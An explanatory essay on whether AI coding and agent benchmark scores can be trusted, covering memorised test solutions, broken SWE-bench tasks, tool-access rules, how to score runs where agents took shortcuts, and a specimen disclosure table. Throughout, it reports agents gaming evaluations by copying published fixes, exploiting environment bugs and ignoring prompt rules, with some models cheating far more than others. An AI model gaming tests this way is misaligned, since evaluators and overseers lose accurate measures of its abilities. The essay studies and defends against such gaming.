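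MaxxBench applies this idea to coding. Its makers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The alterations may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

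The same study found more direct signs of familiarity on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests, though neither its instructions nor its tools had provided them. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. A judging model counted these cases, and Kimi may have guessed some of the rules, but the increase is hard to explain by guessing alone. Keeping the tests out of an agent's container doesn't help if the model has already learned them in training.

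### Grading live tasks by their effects

Some tasks, such as finding the latest change to a software project, have no fixed answer that could leak. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) grades such tasks by what the agent does. Its tasks run on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to databases, web services and other tools.

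One agent first explores the real servers until it achieves a goal. A model then turns the log of that run into a list of effects a solution should produce, such as a certain value appearing in a tool's output. The list may also include forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong record. A program checks the effects and ignores the final answer, so an agent that remembers a value but never retrieves it gets no credit.

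People who reviewed 750 results judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Grading by final answer could therefore have penalised correct work on about one task in five. But an agent can pass this benchmark and still tell the user something wrong, because nothing checks what it reports.

The servers also change. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded runs, only 33% of the completed calls gave identical results. The rate was 90% for developer tools but 19–25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results. An agent tested in July might face different tasks from one tested in May. The researchers therefore replayed the recorded responses for their published comparison of 24 models. This gives every agent the same conditions, but a call that the original agent never made returns an error, so an agent that finds a new way to solve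 the task fails.

The grader seems to reject a lot of good work. For one strong model, Qwen3.6-35B, the reviewers agreed with the grader on 74% of results, including about 95% of the passes. If *x* is their rate of agreement on failures and the model passed about half its tasks, then

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5*x* = 0.74

which gives *x* = 0.53, so the reviewers disputed nearly half of the failures. The paper's headline agreement of 0.76 doesn't contradict this, because it measures how well the reviewers agreed with each other. The best model solved 51% of the tasks, and its real ability may be considerably higher. Kamiński and colleagues themselves describe their scores as lower bounds.

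### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had public solutions and almost none of these protections. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

It chose 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task's tests load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. For example, a SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

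The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models found difficult. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If an agent can't fairly solve any of them, the highest honest score is 83.6%, and the best model was already close to that. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score and suggested that it had memorized some of the solutions.

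OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, and found evidence that all three had memorised some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced exact details of the description and the fix. GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have given hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is unknown how many points memorisation added.

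In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had questioned models about SWE-bench Pro and found less memorisation, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also chose SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

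OpenAI withdrew the recommendation months later, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

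The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a suspiciously high score for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Some faults make a task too easy, and the agents flagged these in 4.1% of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The other faults, which affect about 23–25% of the tasks, mostly make an honest pass less likely. If they made an honest pass impossible, the highest honest score would be 75–77%. A model may sometimes guess a missing detail from the surrounding code, but copying or remembering the official fix would also explain the extra points.

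Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised the overall score of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro.

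DeepSWE may not remain useful for long either, given how far scores fell on MaxxBench's altered versions of its tasks. OpenAI named no successor this time, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of adapting old bug reports. OpenAI's GDPval takes a somewhat similar approach to other kinds of professional work. Experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which takes far more labour than running a set of tests.

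## Which tools to allow, and how to report the score

A programmer who met the `kernS` crash at work would probably start by searching for the error message. If a newer release of SymPy contained the fix, copying it would be good practice, because other people would already have tested it. People who want agents to have ordinary tools argue that a test without them measures an artificial ability. NIST partly agrees, because full internet access may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

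The opposing argument is that a test no longer measures independent problem-solving once the agent can copy a published solution. Shao and colleagues note that this is true even when the agent is allowed to search.

### One bug with a public fix

Suppose an agent passes the tests by downloading the newer release and copying the repaired `kernS` function. For a company that runs an old version of SymPy and wants it to stop crashing, the pass is good evidence that the agent can help, because the company doesn't care who wrote the repair. The same pass is nearly useless to SymPy's own maintainers, because no newer release fixes the bugs they are working on. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can debug from the code alone also learns nothing from it.

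The argument from realism is right about tools but often wrong about tasks. Programmers do search the web, but most of the bugs they work on don't have a published fix, whereas every bug in SWE-bench Verified does. Suppose an agent repairs 95% of bugs when it can find the fix and 60% when no fix exists, and one in ten of a company's bugs has a public fix. The company should expect a success rate of

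0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%

An agent with web access would score 95% on a benchmark made only of old bugs. That score would be wrong by more than 30 points, even though the agent had the same tools as the programmer.

A useful question about a source is whether it would still be available for a new problem of the same kind. Documentation would be, unlike a walkthrough of the test question. Some sources, such as FactorDB, a public database of already factored numbers, fall in between. In its hacking tests, CAISI considers it legitimate for agents to use FactorDB but not to look up walkthroughs, and security researchers also use FactorDB on real systems. But if it contains a challenge's number only because an earlier contestant submitted it, it serves as an answer key for that challenge.

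Dong and colleagues set different rules for different settings. A benchmark that hosts its own copies of websites can block everything else. On the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested, so they recommend dating the tasks and the reference answers. Inside a company, the answers may be in the document index that the agent searches, or developers may train the next model on logs from the last evaluation.

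### CAISI's recommendations

CAISI recommends closing loopholes in the task, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark. It based these recommendations on the cheating it found in its own records.

CAISI changed its network policy to close loopholes. Agents had mostly used the internet to install software packages, so CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In hacking tests, agents can install packages and reach a list of approved sites. CAISI will keep checking what agents try to reach, in case the limits block legitimate work. When OpenAI's ExploitGym incident began, agents were allowed to use the network only to install packages, so even that access needs monitoring.

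The old prompts were both too loose and too strict. On CVE-Bench, CAISI's prompt didn't tell agents that they had to use the specified vulnerability, but it forbade them to look up any further details. This kept them from downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. Under the new prompt, agents may download and inspect the code but may not look up exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. They are also warned that causing the right outcome by another method counts as a failure.

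NIST advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", and CAISI is moving its rules into labelled blocks, separate from hints. People can find and remove the affected runs afterwards if violations are rare, but if they are common, a judging model can fail those runs automatically during scoring.

Agreeing on tools for each benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but doesn't make them valid. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the version history on SWE-bench Pro, its own Composer 2.5 lost about 21 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. A shared standard that left the web and the version history open could therefore favour one model heavily. If the specification is public, outsiders can at least propose a correction when they find a new loophole, as NIST suggests.

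### The objection about obedience

A rule in the prompt works only if the agent follows it, so the score partly measures obedience. Enforcing the rule doesn't remove this problem.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and would solve 60 by their own work. The prompt tells them not to look up solutions. Agent A complies and scores 60%. Agent B looks up the solution on 30 tasks, passes all of them, and solves 42 of the other 70. B scores 72% if nobody enforces the rule, which is 12 points above A, and 42% if the evaluator counts those 30 runs as failures, which is 18 points below. Both agents would score 60% only if a technical barrier kept B from looking up solutions.

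Stricter wording of the rule can also affect some models much more than others, as it did with GPT-5 and o3 on the impossible contest problems. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how much cheating it observes.

Evaluators should block forbidden actions where they can and use prompt rules only for those they can't block, such as exploiting a different vulnerability from the one assigned. Counting broken rules separately is more useful than combining obedience and ability in one score, even for an employer who cares equally about both. A combined score of 42% could come from a weak agent that follows instructions or a stronger one that doesn't.

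### Scoring a run that used a shortcut

Agent B's score also depends heavily on how its 30 lookups are counted. The example so far assumes that B chose at random which solutions to look up, so it could have solved 18 of the 30 tasks (60%) unaided. But agents more often take shortcuts when they are stuck. If B could have solved only six of those tasks unaided, its true ability would be 48%.

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Score if B took shortcuts at random | Score if B took them mostly when stuck |
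|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 72% | 72% |
| Count them as failures | 42% | 42% |
| Exclude them | 60% | 60% |
| Rerun them with the shortcut closed | 60% | 48% |

Exclusion gives the right answer only in the first case. In the second, it removes mostly hard tasks and overstates B's ability by 12 points. It also leaves each agent with a different set of tasks, which makes comparisons unreliable.

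Counting the runs as failures is easy and gives developers no reason to tolerate shortcuts. It suits a public leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench uses it. But the score may understate what an agent could have done without the shortcut. That is a serious fault in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that copied an exploit may also have been able to write one.

Rerunning a question that the agent solved by a shortcut comes closest to measuring the intended capability. When Anthropic reran 11 BrowseComp questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way, the model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have been too harsh. But reruns cost money, and the agent may find another shortcut. The evaluator should also rerun questions where the agent tried a shortcut and failed. An agent that used its whole budget looking for an answer key never tried to solve the question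 as intended, and if the evaluator reruns only the passes, that attempt still counts as a failure.

If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can report two scores, one counting shortcut runs as passes and the other counting them as failures. For B, these are 72% and 42%, and its true ability lies between them in both cases. Readers can also see from such a wide range that the result deserves little weight. The range can still be wrong if the reviewers missed some shortcuts, or if failed shortcuts left the agent too little time to solve the tasks legitimately.

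### METR's time-horizon rule

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When the cheating attempts were counted as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the choice of scoring rule moves the model by

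4.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 16.5 months

of progress. Anyone plotting the trend could place GPT-5.6 Sol well over a year ahead of its position under the standard rule without running another test.

Changing how a few runs are counted can have this effect because METR had few long tasks. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. If a model passes most of the shorter tasks, the crossing point depends heavily on those five, and a few disputed passes among them can move it far beyond the length of the longest task.

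The 11.3-hour figure probably underestimates the model's honest ability, since the model could presumably have completed some of the flagged tasks without cheating. But METR fixed its rule for scoring those tasks in advance, which helps when comparing models. Evaluators who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick whichever one gave the headline score they wanted.

### When only the setup changes

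A change in the test setup can move a score by tens of points, even when the agent takes no shortcuts. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the first perfect score by any model. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

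In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup as 79%. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points when both use the standard setup, but trails by 21 when GPT-6.2 Astra uses the adapted one. The perfect score is evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with a suitable setup. It can't show which model is better, because these figures don't include a score for Fable 5.2 with a setup adapted for it.

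The software around a model can matter just as much in office work. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) describes Leni, a business agent that beat its underlying model by 11 points on SpreadsheetBench Verified and about 15 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Most of the gain came from the harness, specialist models and the method of choosing between them, while checking the work added only 1.5 points. The figures come from a single-author paper about one system, so other agents may gain more or less. But a table that listed Leni's results under the model's name would overstate the model's own scores by 11 and about 15 points.

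A standard setup is better for comparing models, and an adapted one is better for estimating the most a model can do. A company choosing a product needs results from the whole system it would buy. Problems arise mainly when a leaderboard puts these three kinds of result in one column.

### Limits that understate ability

Blocking the web removes documentation along with the answers, so a lower offline score doesn't prove that the online score was inflated. An evaluator can separate the two effects by testing old bugs with public fixes and new bugs without them, each with the web on and off. Suppose the results are:

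| | Web on | Web off | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bugs, fixes public | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| New bugs, no fixes public | 66% | 58% | 8 points |

The eight-point drop on new bugs can't come from losing access to fixes, because there were none to find. If documentation helps equally with both groups, the other 15 points of the drop on old bugs come from losing that access. The best estimate of the agent's score on old bugs with documentation but without the fixes would then be 70%, eight points above the offline result.

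Cursor didn't include new bugs in its SWE-bench Pro comparison, but Opus 4.6's result provides a rough check. Its score fell by less than a point without the web or the history, so legitimate work on those tasks probably didn't depend much on either. The large drops for Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 are therefore more likely to have come from losing access to answers. However, a newer model might use documentation more skilfully, and would then lose more legitimate help as well.

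A broken environment, like a very tight limit, can make a capable agent fail. Dong and colleagues re-examined 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, and found that five came from broken tasks. Agents had encountered search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WebArena, which uses copies of websites, the automatic checks wrongly rejected the agent's work in five of 23 failures. The samples are small, but they show why evaluators should read some failures as well as passes.

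An understated score does the most harm in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model can look safer than it is if the sandbox lacks an ordinary tool. There is therefore a stronger reason to allow a wide range of tools in these tests, and to do the closer monitoring this requires.

### Can a benchmark stay valid?

Shao and colleagues recommend checking validity again after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or grader. They describe how benchmarks have grown from fixed question sets into live environments that respond to the agent. Each step made tests more realistic but also gave agents more to observe and influence, so the checks have to expand too, from tracing the questions' sources to repeatedly attacking the benchmark.

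The results on SWE-bench Pro support auditing each model separately. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated far more often than GPT-5.1 on the same tasks, so a check made with the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one's scores. However, this approach takes a lot of work, because every model release could require another audit. Until that audit is finished, readers have only the unaudited score.

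Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, put more weight on secure design from the start. Their repairs had worked much better on benchmarks with sounder designs. If the agent can't reach the grader, the score no longer depends on whether a particular model tampers with it, and later audits don't have to check for that. But secure grading doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a website or from the model's memory. Evaluators need to secure the grader by design and also check repeatedly for sources of answers, because those sources change even when the benchmark doesn't.

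Others look for evidence outside automatically graded benchmarks, and METR has partly done the same. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

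An agent can't pass such a task by editing a test file. But expert reviewers are slow, can disagree, and may reward work that merely looks impressive. A verdict of "useful" also depends on what METR's staff need. The result is good evidence that ability on checkable tasks doesn't carry over fully to research judgement, but it would be hard for another group to reproduce.

Testing models on real work avoids the gap between benchmark tasks and the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is one employer's standard, and a model that falls just short of it could still be very useful.

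The technology writer Naam (2026) reports a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark task, the benchmark figures are extrapolations, and the companies may judge success differently, so these ratios don't measure score inflation. There could be a large gap even if an agent earned its whole benchmark score legitimately.

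An experiment can measure usefulness more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it less likely that this difference came from better workers using the better model. But the pilot covers one task, and because it compares two models with each other, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also still relies on the script's running time, which an agent could fake if nobody checked the program.

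Field evidence can also depend on the company under test. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, relying mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such information may be more revealing than another benchmark score, but benchmarks remain useful partly because outsiders can check their results by rerunning the test.

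### A specimen disclosure

An outsider can check a score only if the evaluator reports how it came about. NIST recommends sharing transcripts, or a representative subset if some questions must stay private. If even that is impossible, evaluators can still publish their settings and their method of review. A useful report might look like this one, for an invented agent on an invented benchmark of 300 bugs:

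| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can repair bugs in Python projects without access to an existing fix |
| System | Model version, harness version and settings; the developer's standard setup, with no changes for this benchmark |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1, with task images built on 3 November 2026 |
| Tools | Command line, file editor and an internal package mirror; no web access |
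| Prompt rules | "Do not obtain a later version of the project"; full prompt attached |
| Budget | One attempt per task, up to four hours each |
| Grader | Hidden tests in a fresh container; expected values stay outside it |
| Review | A model read all 300 transcripts, and people checked every flag |
| Reviewer accuracy | Caught 34 of 40 known shortcuts (85%) |
| Shortcuts found | 29 runs tried to get a later release; 24 of them passed |
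| Score as graded | 213 of 300 (71.0%) |
| Shortcut passes counted as failures | 189 of 300 (63.0%) |
| Main score, after rerunning all 29 | 201 of 300 (67.0%), 95% interval about 62–72% |
| Known faults | Reviewers consider six tasks unsolvable; all six count as failures |
| Records | 60 complete transcripts published; the rest available to auditors |

The main score counts the 189 passes that used no shortcut, plus 12 from the rerun, in which the evaluator replaced the mirror with copies frozen before each fix. The evaluator chose this rule before the test.

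The reviewer's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many shortcut passes it missed. If it caught 85% of them, there were about 24 / 0.85 ≈ 28 in total, so four may remain in the main score. Counting those as failures would lower the score by 1.3 points. Excluding the six unsolvable tasks would instead raise the main score to 68.4% (201 of 294).

Readers interested in a different claim can use a different row. For example, 71% is the relevant figure for a company that only wants to patch old software and is happy for the agent to install a later release.
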